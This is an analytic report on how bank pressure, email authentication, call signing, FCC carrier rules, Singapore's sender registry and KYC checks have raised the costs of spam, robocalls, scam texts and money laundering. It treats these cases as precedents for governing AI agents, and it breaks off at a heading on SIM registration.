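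Even so, a programme could survive the loss of one account. If a bank holds back 10% of revenue for six months, it holds about 5% of a year's revenue at any time. A pharmacy with high margins can afford to lose that once a year. Losing an account every two months, along with the sales missed between accounts, would be much harder to afford.

### What happened when banks closed the accounts

Levchenko and colleagues had only argued that pressure on banks should work. Over the next year, card networks and brand owners tried it. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeit goods and increased its fines. Brand owners could make a test purchase and complain to the card network, which would identify the seller's bank and tell it to act.

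McCoy and colleagues followed 40 affiliate programmes, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software, over two years. They attempted 676 purchases, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days. The next table shows what happened when the researchers tried to buy from a programme again after one of its accounts disappeared.

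| Next purchase | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Pharmacies mostly responded to complaints by switching banks. They were no more likely to stop accepting the researchers' payments than pharmacies that had lost an account for another reason. The software programmes were about twice as likely to stop, but this estimate is based on only 16 accounts. Some purchases may also have failed only because the seller recognised a test buyer.

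The sellers' statements support the numbers. In November 2011 one programme selling counterfeit software told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A Latvian bank that several programmes used had also collapsed at about that time for unrelated reasons, so the complaints were not the only cause of the sellers' problems.

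Programmes selling software suffered more than pharmacies, largely because one manufacturer was relentless. It complained about every programme and then about each new account a programme opened, so even banks specialising in risky clients had little reason to take on these programmes. The complaints against pharmacies were less thorough, and the pharmacies were more numerous, more sophisticated and more profitable.

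The surviving merchants adapted, but usually at a price:

- Some screened out test buyers by demanding identity documents. One affiliate of a pharmacy that did this said that only about 10% of orders were being completed.
- Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the complaining manufacturer's products, since only a brand's owner could complain about it.
- Pharmacies increasingly disguised what they were selling from the card networks. Close to 90% of their transactions carried the correct category code in 2010, compared with about 30% in the last two months of the study. Banks often closed such accounts quickly once they found out.
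- Programmes that lost card payments tried alternatives, including Bitcoin. By all accounts this failed for the software sellers, presumably because customers did not want the trouble.

Enforcement cost only a few tens of dollars for a test purchase, but it also made lawful pharmacies pay partly for the conduct of unlawful ones. Visa's new rules classed online pharmacies as high-risk merchants, which can pay 10% or more of their revenue for card processing, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2%.

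### Refusing mail that cannot prove its origin

Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail by proving, cryptographically or through public records, that it comes from the domain it names. Bulk senders must also offer one-click unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Google applies the full rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts, and it can delay or reject mail that breaks them.

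Google's rules require senders to offer an opt-out, much as CAN-SPAM does, but they change what happens by default to senders who don't comply. A spammer who ignored CAN-SPAM risked a lawsuit that would probably never come, whereas one who ignores Google's rules may not reach the inbox. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65% in 2024.

That figure measures compliance rather than spam. Authentication makes it harder to send mail in a bank's name, and it ties complaints to a domain. But spammers can authenticate their own domains, and a domain is one of the cheapest items in the table of replacement costs. The rules' effectiveness therefore depends on how quickly mail providers stop trusting a bad domain and how little they trust a new one.

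### The spammers who did not need a bank

Pressure on banks worked best, but only against spammers who were selling something. Storm's other campaigns tried to infect computers, and they succeeded about once in every 180,000 to 265,000 messages, far more often than the pharmacy spam produced a sale. These campaigns took no card payments, so there was no merchant account to close. Kanich and colleagues also describe spammers who make their money on the stock market by buying a little-traded share, praising it in millions of emails and profiting when the price rises.

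These measures barely affected criminals who choose their victims carefully. They can send a few dozen messages, well below Google's threshold for bulk mail, and ask for a bank transfer or a password. States that send email to steal secrets don't depend on paying customers. CAN-SPAM had its clearest effect on careless companies with a name and an address, most of which learned to honour opt-out requests. For the high-volume sellers in between, the bank account was the only essential resource that was slow to replace. Even then, only the manufacturer that kept complaining drove many of them out of business.

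## What reduced illegal robocalls and scam texts?

A robocall is an automatically dialed call that plays a recorded or artificial voice. Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). That count comes from YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, and includes lawful calls such as appointment reminders and school closure notices.

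The phone network is a useful precedent for AI agents because American regulators have tried many kinds of rules on it. They first put duties on callers, then on the phone companies that connect the calls, and most recently required those companies to check one another.

### A list that callers must consult

The Do Not Call Registry, which opened in 2003, lets people list phone numbers that telemarketers may not call with advertisements unless they have permission or an existing relationship with the customer. The registry held more than 258 million numbers at the end of fiscal year 2025, 4.8 million more than a year earlier, according to the FTC, the consumer protection agency that runs it.

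Fraudsters have no reason to consult the list, so on its own it does little to stop them. But complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell from about 5 million in fiscal 2021 to about 2 million in 2024. In 2025 they rose to more than 2.6 million, roughly 30% above the previous year but still about half the 2021 figure. Complaints about robocalls peaked in 2017, fell steadily until 2024 and then rose slightly.

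To explain the fall, the FTC points to its enforcement rather than to callers' obedience. It has brought cases against internet phone companies that carried illegal calls and against suppliers of the dialling software. These companies and suppliers are gatekeepers in the sense used earlier. The agency also publishes complaints daily, with the number that called and the time, and several makers of call-blocking tools have reported that this helps them identify abusive callers. The list may therefore hinder fraudsters a little, because it gives people somewhere to complain and gives gatekeepers data from those complaints.

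Complaints are an imperfect measure of how many illegal calls are made. People may stop reporting calls because they have given up, or because their phone now labels the calls as spam and they don't answer.

Since 2003 the FTC has sued 570 companies and 449 individuals over unwanted calls and collected nearly $400 million. It has averaged fewer than ten lawsuits a year against an industry that can place a billion calls in a week.

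### How carriers sign calls

For years fraudsters could make any number appear on a victim's phone (spoofing) and could replace a blocked number for free. Since June 2021 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, has required large carriers to authenticate caller numbers with a system called STIR/SHAKEN. Smaller carriers had later deadlines.

The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes the technical process, which works roughly like this:

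1. A customer places a call. The phone company that puts it on the network considers how well it knows this customer and whether the customer has a right to use the number displayed.
2. The company writes its answer, a grade of A, B or C, into a short digital record, together with the calling number and its own name. It then signs the record cryptographically. This signed statement is the attestation.
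3. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The carrier at the other end checks the signature with the signer's public key. A valid signature shows which company signed the call and that nobody has changed the number on the way.
5. That carrier's software weighs the grade along with other signals, and connects the call, labels it "spam likely" or blocks it.

| Grade | What the signing company vouches for |
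|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer may use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use this number |
| C (gateway) | Neither; the call typically came from outside its network |

A company needs a digital certificate to sign calls, and an industry body called the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority sets the rules for who can get one. The duty to sign calls therefore falls entirely on phone companies, and signing does not require a fraudster's cooperation.

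### Most calls lose their signature or never had one

In 2025, 85% of the traffic between seven of the largest American carriers carried a signature, compared with 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones, according to the GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*. TNS sells call-analysis services to carriers. Its report for the previous year put the large carriers' share at 86%, so that share has stopped rising.

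The main cause of the gap is old equipment. STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls over internet protocol (IP), and many small and rural carriers still run older switches that can't pass a call's signature along. A signed call loses its signature if any part of its route uses one of these switches. TNS says carriers are replacing them slowly because of their finances.

For this reason, a much smaller share of calls arrives signed than the large carriers' figures suggest. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2025* puts the share at 40.4%, after a steady decline since the previous October. TransNexus sells call-signing software, so it benefits from more signing, and its data come from carriers that use its products. But the Congressional Research Service similarly reports that about 45% of all traffic is fully signed.

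These gaps limit what a carrier can safely do with unsigned calls. Refusing them all would block more than 80% of the traffic between small carriers, including calls from many rural doctors and shopkeepers. As long as so many honest callers lack signatures, a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. Carriers therefore have to be fairly lenient with unsigned calls by default, and fraudsters can exploit that leniency.

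### Why a signed call can still be a scam

The company that signs a call attests to the number without knowing what the caller will say. A fraudster who rents a number under a plausible company name has a right to use it, so the phone company can honestly give the call an A attestation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the system cannot show whether a call is part of a scam or whether an AI will speak once someone answers.

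Phone companies also award the grades themselves, and they earn money from the calls. The technical standard lets each company decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number. Some have accepted a customer's general promise to use only its own numbers, and the carrier Lingo Telecom gave A grades to spoofed calls on that basis. When a call comes through a reseller, the company that signs it may know the reseller but not the reseller's customer.

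An A grade seems to be weak evidence that a call is honest. According to a comment cited by the FCC, 89.4% of calls from the ten companies that TransNexus considered the most prolific sources of robocalls carried an A. TNS found that 93% of signed calls between the large carriers did. Suppose the first percentage holds for all malicious calls and the second for all honest ones, and that 5% of signed calls are malicious. An A grade would then lower the chance that a call is malicious from 5% to 4.8%, and a lower grade would raise it to only 7.4%.

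The two samples are not really comparable, because they come from different vendors and some of the robocalls were probably lawful. Still, if the figures are even roughly right, an A is almost useless for telling honest callers from dishonest ones.

The signatures are still useful because they identify the company that put the call on the network, which speeds up traceback, the process of tracing a call to its source. An industry group asks the carrier that delivered the call where it came from, then asks the next carrier, and so on until it reaches the origin or a dead end. Carriers must answer within 24 hours. With a signature, investigators may learn the originating carrier's name immediately.

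The FCC's Second Triennial Report on STIR/SHAKEN, sent to Congress in 2025, found that the system effectively authenticates caller ID when companies implement it as designed. That finding doesn't measure how many illegal calls the system has prevented. INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association, makes a similar point about the first report. In practice, conditions are often not good. *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*, by TransNexus, counts eight organisations that complained about older network segments when they wrote to the FCC for the second report, and five that complained about undeserved A grades.

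Spoofed, illegal and high-volume robocalls fell by about 11% from 2021 to 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service, and STIR/SHAKEN has received credit for the decline. The Service adds that the effect on total robocalls is hard to pinpoint because their volume fluctuates anyway. Another event in 2022 makes the credit particularly hard to assign.

### The car-warranty calls

Many Americans will remember recorded calls warning that their car's warranty was about to expire. A large share of these calls came from one enterprise, which Roy Cox and Aaron Jones ran through a network of companies that included Sumco Panama. Both men were already banned from telemarketing for life after lawsuits by the FTC and the state of Texas, so the case strongly supports the view that criminals ignore rules.

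The FCC called one enterprise the largest illegal robocall operation it had ever investigated, with more than 8 billion calls since 2018. In the first three months of 2021, the enterprise made over 5 billion calls to more than 500 million phone numbers. It displayed over a million different false caller IDs, an average of about 5,000 calls per false number. Blocking a false number achieved nothing because spoofing a new one was practically free.

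On 7 July 2022, Ohio's attorney general sued Cox, Jones and their associates. The same day, the FCC told eight phone companies to stop carrying the calls and told all other carriers that they could refuse the traffic. On 21 July, it ordered every American carrier to block it.

The calls nearly vanished. When the FCC fined the enterprise almost $300 million in August 2023, it reported that the volume had fallen by 99% since June 2022. (Such fines usually go unpaid, and this one had nothing to do with the fall, which came first.)

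The FCC's figure does not show how much of this drop the general order caused, because it starts from June 2022, before either the lawsuit or the letters to the eight companies. Those companies were the enterprise's known routes onto the network, and they had two weeks' notice before the order reached everyone else. So some of the drop, and possibly most of it, probably came before the order. The lawsuit may also have frightened the people involved, or their customers. The figure also omits any decline between the peak in early 2021 and June 2022.

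The general order may have mattered most afterwards, because it bound every carrier and so left the car-warranty callers with no obvious carrier to switch to. Spammers who lost McColo as a host in 2008 could move to other hosts.

### The total barely moved

The loss of such a large operation produced no clear drop in the national figures. YouMail counted about 50 billion robocalls in both 2021 and 2022, and about 55 billion in 2023. The April 2026 figure of 4.2 billion is equivalent to about 50 billion a year.

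According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of robocalls commonly drops when the authorities stop a major scam or introduce a new countermeasure, then often rebounds as callers find ways around it, for example by using new numbers. Scammers still want cheap ways to reach victims after one supplier is shut down.

But the flat total is weaker evidence of failure than it looks, because it mixes fraud with lawful calls such as pharmacy reminders, and the lawful share may have grown. Complaints to the FTC roughly halved between 2021 and 2025, which would be unlikely if illegal calls had stayed as frequent and as annoying. Most likely, illegal calls fell somewhat, or reached fewer people who would bother to complain, while other automated calls increased. Neither the call totals nor the complaint counts are good enough to show by how much.

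Fraudsters also moved from calls to texts. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, while regulators were tightening the rules on calls. The tightening cannot explain all of the growth, because many honest businesses moved to texting for their own reasons. Texts have no equivalent of call signing, and carriers' vetting of the businesses that send them is voluntary. In 2025, Americans reported losing over $3.5 billion to impostor scams, and texts were the most common way for the impostors to make contact.

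### A list of phone companies

The car-warranty case suggested that the right target was the few phone companies willing to carry the calls. David Frankel, the head of the telecoms company ZipDX, told the FCC in 2025 that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls his company had analysed, and 45 carriers for 90%. If this one company's figures are even roughly right, a fraction of 1% of the country's phone companies carry most of the illegal calls.

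In 2021 the FCC created the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which every phone company must describe what it does to prevent illegal calls and certify whether it signs its calls. Companies write their own filings, so a dishonest one can describe a programme that doesn't exist. The database has force because a second rule bars other carriers from accepting calls from unlisted companies, so a company that is removed loses its connection to the American phone network.

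This registration scheme sets a default treatment for phone companies that refuse to register, and gatekeepers enforce it. That avoids the main defect of the evil bit, because a fraudulent company cannot simply decline to register and carry on.

For a few years the FCC rarely removed companies. In December 2024 it told 2,411 of them to correct deficient filings or explain why they should stay. In early August 2025 it removed 185 companies, each of which had appeared in at least one traceback, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others. Removals continued on a smaller scale in 2026. On 2 September the FCC removed 14 companies and gave all other carriers two days to block them (FCC, 2026). In November it blocked eight more that had ignored traceback requests (Telecompaper, *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations*, 2026).

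There is little sign that the mass removals reduced robocalls. YouMail's figure of 4.2 billion robocalls is from eight months later. One reason may be that a deficient filing is poor evidence of fraud. Many of the 1,200 were perhaps small or defunct businesses that neglected their paperwork. The 185 with a traceback record were better targets.

Another reason may be that the people behind a removed company can start a new one. In a May 2026 proposal, the FCC said it wanted to deter bad companies from setting up new operations to get back onto the network. The STI-GA (2026), which governs call signing, reports that FCC enforcement and other orders led to both the removal and the addition of many authorised companies in 2025.

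New filings are also cheap, at $100 each, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*. The base penalty for submitting false information is $10,000. If a fraudulent phone company carries 10 million calls before the FCC removes it, the fee comes to a thousandth of a cent per call. Setting up a company and finding carriers to connect with costs more than the fee, but far less than counterfeit-drug sellers lost when a bank closed their account. As with domain names, the important factor is how long each listing lasts, because a company that survives for a year can carry a great many calls.

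The other carriers could shorten that time by refusing suspicious companies before the FCC acts, but they have had little reason to because they earn money from the traffic. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC that other carriers kept accepting calls from a company called SK Teleco even though repeated tracebacks had shown them that it was a source of scams.

### What the FCC proposed in 2026

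Over the course of 2026 the FCC tried to close these gaps, one set of gatekeepers at a time.

| Date | Who must act | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April | Companies that sell phone service to callers | Collect and verify customers' identities, with a base penalty of $2,500 per illegal call | Proposed |
| 20 May | All carriers | Investigate and monitor the companies they take calls from | Proposed |
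| 22 July | Companies in the database | More companies must file, and must submit more information; stricter screening | Proposed |
| November | Internet phone companies with direct access to numbers | New national security certifications | Adopted |

Phone companies already have a general KYC duty, but each decides how to meet it. The FCC's April proposal, *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), would require them to obtain at least a name, a physical address, a government identification number and a second phone number from every new or renewing customer. High-volume customers would also have to say why they wanted the service and provide the internet address they would call from. The phone company would check these details against documents and keep them for four years after the customer left. The FCC expects this to deter some scammers and make the rest easier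 to find.

The May proposal applies the same idea one step further up the call chain. Before a carrier accepted calls from another phone company, it would have to find out who owned and ran that company, confirm that it had a real place of business, and ask about past investigations. It would then have to monitor the calls and act on warning signs. A customer's vague promise would no longer justify an A grade. The FCC says it wants to increase both what bad companies must spend to look legitimate and their chance of being caught.

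This second proposal looks like much better value. The United States has about 471 million retail phone connections but fewer than 11,000 companies in the database. Checking those companies thoroughly is far less work than checking everyone with a phone, and the evidence suggests that a few dozen companies carry most of the illegal calls.

The July proposal responds to companies' ability to submit filings and keep them in the database while transmitting illegal calls (FCC, 2026). It would add screening designed to keep bad companies from entering the list, according to *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026). If the screening worked, the effective price of a listing would be well above $100.

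Under a rule the FCC adopted in November, internet phone companies will need new certifications to obtain phone numbers directly, even if they already have access, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. At the same meeting, the commissioners barred China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access, as Mack (2026) reported in *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*. But a company can also get numbers second-hand from another phone company. The FCC (2026) had proposed in March to extend its certifications to everyone who receives numbers, directly or not. Without that extension, a determined fraudster can probably buy numbers from a reseller.

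### Objections from privacy groups and small carriers

The April proposal has drawn the most criticism because it covers ordinary people. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Liu and Quintin (2026) argue in *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme* that phone companies would gather vast amounts of personal information and the plan would still fail to stop the calls. The plan could end the sale of anonymous prepaid phones, according to Stan (2026) in *An FCC plan could end anonymous burner phones in the US*. Sood (2026) reports in *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* that groups supporting survivors of domestic abuse fear some survivors could no longer get or keep a phone safely. By August, 16 organisations had objected on privacy grounds, according to Techdirt's *16 Groups Warn FCC's New 'Robocall Plan' Is Really About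 Dramatically Undermining* (2026).

The FCC replies that banks have collected similar information for decades and that anonymity lets scammers operate. In May it added that it did not want to force companies to collect sensitive data without safeguards.

I think the critics have the stronger argument about individual customers. A person with one prepaid phone cannot make 5 billion calls. The FCC asked whether prepaid customers can place high volumes of illegal calls, which suggests that it did not know. Fraudsters do buy prepaid SIM cards in bulk and put them in machines that send thousands of texts, but a limit on bulk purchases would address that without requiring identification from an abuse survivor. The FCC has also raised the possibility of tiers, with the strictest checks for high-volume callers, which would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

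Small carriers object to the cost. A national carrier can easily afford to have staff inspect incorporation papers, but the expense is serious for a rural company with a few thousand customers and no scammers among them. Industry groups asked the FCC to publish guidance instead and to protect companies that followed it from penalties. The Cloud Communications Alliance suggested letting a phone company rely on checks that a different company had already done. The FCC refused for the time being, saying this could create a loophole and might be as hard to comply with as the checks themselves. The loophole is a real concern because some companies have given out A grades too freely.

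At the proposed $2,500 per call, a company that let through a million illegal calls would face a base penalty of $2.5 billion. No small phone company could pay that, so above a fairly low number of calls, further violations would not increase what it actually pays. The penalty would mostly affect large, solvent carriers, which might respond by turning away honest customers who look unusual.

### Telnyx and the false customers

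A 2024 case shows why identity checks are difficult. Over two days in February of that year, callers who had opened accounts under false names with Telnyx, an internet phone company, placed 1,797 calls. They posed as the FCC's "Fraud Prevention Team", which does not exist, and some of the people they called were FCC staff.

In February 2025 the FCC proposed fining Telnyx $4,492,500, or $2,500 per call. It alleged that Telnyx had accepted the names and addresses it was given without adequately checking them. Telnyx denied the allegations and said it had done more than the rules required. A proposed fine is only an accusation, and Telnyx had a point, since the rules at the time did not list any particular steps.

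A fraudster can get past a check of this sort by inventing a name. Under the April proposal, the fraudster would need a forged or stolen identity, which costs more but is hardly prohibitive. The FCC acknowledges that bad customers may supply fake or stolen details. Quick detection limited the damage in this case to fewer than 2,000 calls, and an honest customer would not have noticed it.

### Singapore labels unregistered senders

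Singapore has gone further than the United States to control scam texts. Business texts there can display a name instead of a phone number. In December 2021, fraudsters used the name of OCBC, one of the country's largest banks, to send texts that appeared in the same thread as the bank's genuine messages. About 790 customers lost a total of S$13.7 million.

In March 2022 the government opened a registry where organisations could reserve their sender names so that nobody else could use them. Registration was voluntary, and fraudsters could still send texts under unreserved names. Since 31 January 2023, anyone who wants to display a name has had to register, and texts from unregistered senders appear under the heading "Likely-SCAM".

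The second stage made unregistered senders look like criminals, whereas under the voluntary scheme they had looked like any other business. Honest businesses that forget to register suffer too, but they can fix the problem with some paperwork. Because nearly all of them have an urgent reason to do so, a missing registration is a strong warning sign. In American call signing, a missing signature has never become one.

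Singapore's telecoms regulator reported that text message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But the starting quarter was unusually bad because it included the attack on OCBC's customers. The fall also came before the labels, so it can only be evidence for the voluntary stage.

Total scam cases recorded by the police still rose from about 24,000 in 2021 to about 51,500 in 2024, then fell by roughly a quarter in the first half of 2025. Most victims now meet the fraudster on a messaging app or social media, where the registry does not apply.

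The registry surely pushed some fraudsters to other channels, but most of the growth in scams came from schemes that had never depended on text messages. A registry of sender names could not have prevented those. Text messages accounted for only about 10% of scam cases in 2021, or some 2,400. Even if every one of those had moved to WhatsApp or Telegram, they would explain less than a tenth of the increase by 2024.

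## What do identity checks cost criminals, and everyone else?

The FCC's proposed checks on phone customers copy a duty that banks have had for decades. This duty, usually called "know your customer" (KYC), requires providers to verify customers' identities before serving them. In the United States it comes mainly from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. Banks there must also assess the risk that customers are laundering money, which means disguising where criminal income came from, and report suspicious transactions and cash transactions over $10,000, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets similar standards that more than 180 countries have agreed to follow.

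The rules are meant to keep criminals from getting accounts, leave a trail to a real person when a criminal gets one anyway, and give the police useful reports. Even if they fail at the first aim, they could still be worth having for the other two.

### Companies for customers who give no name

A criminal who doesn't want an account in their own name can use a shell company, which has a legal identity but no real business. Most shell companies are lawful. Under the FATF's standards, authorities must be able to find out who controls a shell company, which in practice depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask customers for identification.

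In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identities. Posing as 21 consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which documents they would need. They assigned the emails at random. In some, the customer came from a low-risk country such as Sweden. In others, the customer worked in government procurement in a country known for corruption, or was a citizen of a country associated with terrorism who worked for a Muslim charity in Saudi Arabia. The researchers counted a firm as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID.

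Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% asked for none at all. The table shows the average number of firms each kind of customer would have to approach to get one offer of a company without showing any identification.

| Customer | International sample | US sample |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 11.5 | 9 |
| Corruption risk | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| Terrorism risk | 18.5 | 17.4 |

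The apparently corrupt customer had about as easy a time as the harmless one. Fewer firms answered, but those that did were less likely to demand certified documents. The apparent terrorist had to write to more firms, though still fewer than 20.

To the researchers' surprise, a customer had to approach more firms in tax havens (about 25) than in developing countries (12) or rich ones (8) before one offered an untraceable company. In eight countries, including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Denmark, no firm ever offered one. In the American sample, only 10 of 1,722 firms asked for certified identification. Allred, Findley and colleagues likewise found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied less than firms in developing countries.

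All these countries had accepted the same standard. Several of those that license and inspect company-formation firms had near-perfect records, whereas the United States did not license them. Poorer countries did better, so money was probably not the obstacle. Telling firms about the standard or the FATF's penalties made no difference. But when emails to American firms mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforced disclosure, the share offering an untraceable company fell from 11.1% to 7.6%, presumably because the firms knew that the tax authority could take action against them.

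To get around all these checks, a criminal only had to send a few more emails. One firm offered the apparent terrorist an anonymous company for an extra $25. Even if only one firm in a thousand were willing, an AI agent could write to a thousand firms for very little money. Refusals would deter such a search only if they carried some risk, such as being reported, and few firms threatened to report the customer.

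The researchers sent these emails more than a decade ago. They also never bought a company, so some firms might have asked for documents later. A shell company is also little use for moving money without a bank account, and banks might catch what the company sellers miss. In a later experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, set up shell companies and asked all the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between risky and innocuous companies, if at all. They were also indifferent to how much money the customer offered, which counts against the explanation that banks overlook risk for profit. The researchers think banks may follow the same routine for everyone.

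Monitoring can also fail after a customer opens an account. TD Bank failed to monitor $18.3 trillion of transactions over ten years, although The Regulatory Review notes that its compliance programme remained adequate on paper. In October 2024, the bank pleaded guilty to a money laundering conspiracy and faced over $3 billion in penalties.

Some evidence suggests that stricter enforcement keeps criminals out. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites a study of Colombia in which stricter enforcement reduced criminals' bank deposits. The banks then had less to lend, so unrelated businesses got fewer loans.

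### A register of owners that most companies can ignore

The second aim, a trail to a real person, fails if the trail stops at a company whose owner nobody recorded. Congress tried to fix this in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act. From 2024, most small companies had to tell FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, who owned or controlled them. FinCEN expected more than 30 million companies to report.

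In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners, so the rule now covers only foreign companies registered to do business there. A criminal can stay off the register by forming an American company, and American incorporation firms were among the least likely to ask for identification in the shell company experiment.

It is hard to say how much the exemption hindered the police. Companies reported their own owners, so a criminal could have named someone else. But a deliberately false report was a crime, and prosecutors might have found it easier to prove than money laundering. They lost that advantage so that millions of honest companies could avoid some paperwork, and the register had not existed long enough to show whether this was worthwhile.

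### Do the reports help the police?

The evidence is better for the third aim. The FATF reviews each country about once a decade, on a schedule set well in advance. Countries make over 85% of their improvements in the three years after a review starts. Fracassi and colleagues used this timing as a natural experiment, comparing countries under review with similar countries that were not. Detected money laundering cases rose by 31% in the reviewed countries.

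The same comparison found no measurable change in drug prices, overdoses, human trafficking, corruption or fraud over four years. It could have missed a modest effect, because crime statistics are noisy and better detection can make crime appear to rise. Criminals may also have moved their money to countries with weaker rules.

*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) also concludes that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. But the system produces far more reports than anyone uses. According to The Regulatory Review, Reuter argues that banks have good reason to report too much and no reason to fight laundering itself. A bank gets into trouble for failing to file a report, while the police have to read the unnecessary ones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress,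 found that American officials do not collect the information needed to tell how well their own efforts work.

### A thousandth of criminal income

*Anti-money laundering* (Pol, 2020), the best-known assessment of the whole system, estimates that anti-money-laundering rules affect less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs over a hundred times what the authorities recover.

Pol reached these figures by dividing published estimates. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), criminals generate about $3 trillion a year and authorities intercept about $3 billion of it, or 0.1%. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance and pay another $8 billion in penalties. Pol warns that the data are poor and that his findings cannot be definitive.

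Pol's worldwide total of $3 billion looks too low. The US Department of Justice reports that its forfeiture fund alone took in about $2 billion a year on average between fiscal 2016 and 2025, and $2.3 billion in 2025. The average is about two-thirds of Pol's total. But some of this property came from ordinary arrests that did not involve a bank's checks.

More recent estimates are higher but still low. Fracassi and colleagues put the share of illicit funds that authorities intercept, seize or forfeit at between 0.1% and 1.1%. For Europe, World Finance's *Europe's dirty money problem* cites an estimate from the EU's criminal justice agency that police confiscate about 2% of organised crime's assets each year. PA Consulting puts the figure at under 2%, and says the financial sector spent €80 billion on fighting financial crime in 2025.

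Fracassi and colleagues cite $3.1 trillion in illicit funds for 2023 and compliance costs of $200 billion to $400 billion a year. If the authorities recover 1.1% of those funds, they recover about $34 billion, and compliance costs roughly six to twelve times as much. Pol's ratio of costs to recovered funds may therefore be too high by a factor of ten or more, but the rules would still cost far more than they recover.

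Recoveries are a poor measure of the benefit, however. Fracassi and colleagues object that recoveries leave out deterrence, meaning crimes that people never commit because the proceeds would be too hard to use. Recoveries also leave out the extra money criminals spend on more complicated laundering. If the rules added ten cents to the cost of laundering each dollar, criminals would lose $300 billion a year on Pol's figures, and none of it would appear in the seizure statistics.

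This objection can be roughly tested. If the rules hinder criminals, laundering should have become more expensive or more difficult, but Nazzari and Reuter find no evidence that it has. This finding is stronger evidence against the rules than Pol's ratio because it directly concerns costs to criminals. However, prices in a secret market are hard to observe, and laundering might be even cheaper without the rules.

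### What a fake account costs

For online accounts, the prices are easier to observe. Most platforms text a code to anyone opening an account, to check that a person with a working phone number is behind it. Sellers in a large grey market offer access to phone numbers that can pass this check. According to its *Methodology*, the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index collects these sellers' prices every day and gives more weight to offers with more stock when it averages them.

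Anton Dek and colleagues analysed a year of these prices in *Science* in 2025. The second column below comes from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The third uses the profit model to show how many messages the bulk fraudster described earlier, who takes in $10 per million, must send from each account to cover the cost of verifying it, ignoring running costs.

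| Country of the phone number | Average price of one verification | Messages needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | 493,000 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 324,000 |
| United States | $0.26 | 26,000 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 10,000 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 8,000 |

A bulk fraudster who needs Japanese accounts would lose money unless the platform were very slow to shut the accounts down. If AI agents succeeded ten times as often, as considered earlier, all these break-even points would fall to a tenth.

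A small seller who wants 100 accounts for fake reviews would pay $493 at the Japanese price and $26 at the American one, which might deter a careless rule-breaker. Targeted criminals and states would hardly notice the cost, since even 10,000 Japanese verifications come to less than $50,000.

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and photo ID rules, though it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Russia has long required identification to buy a SIM card, yet its numbers were the cheapest of the five. As with shell companies, enforcing the rule seems to matter more than having it.

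High verification prices in one country also don't fully protect the people who live there. A fraudster can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about an American election. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so anyone running an influence campaign on those apps needs local numbers. Across 61 national elections, the price of a verification rose an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram in the month before the vote. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

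Platforms can raise criminals' costs without asking honest users for a passport. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large seller and over 90% of the time with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because many platforms now block virtual numbers bought in bulk. A buyer who had to pay for failed attempts would spend nearly five times the first seller's advertised price for each verified account.

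### Registering SIM cards

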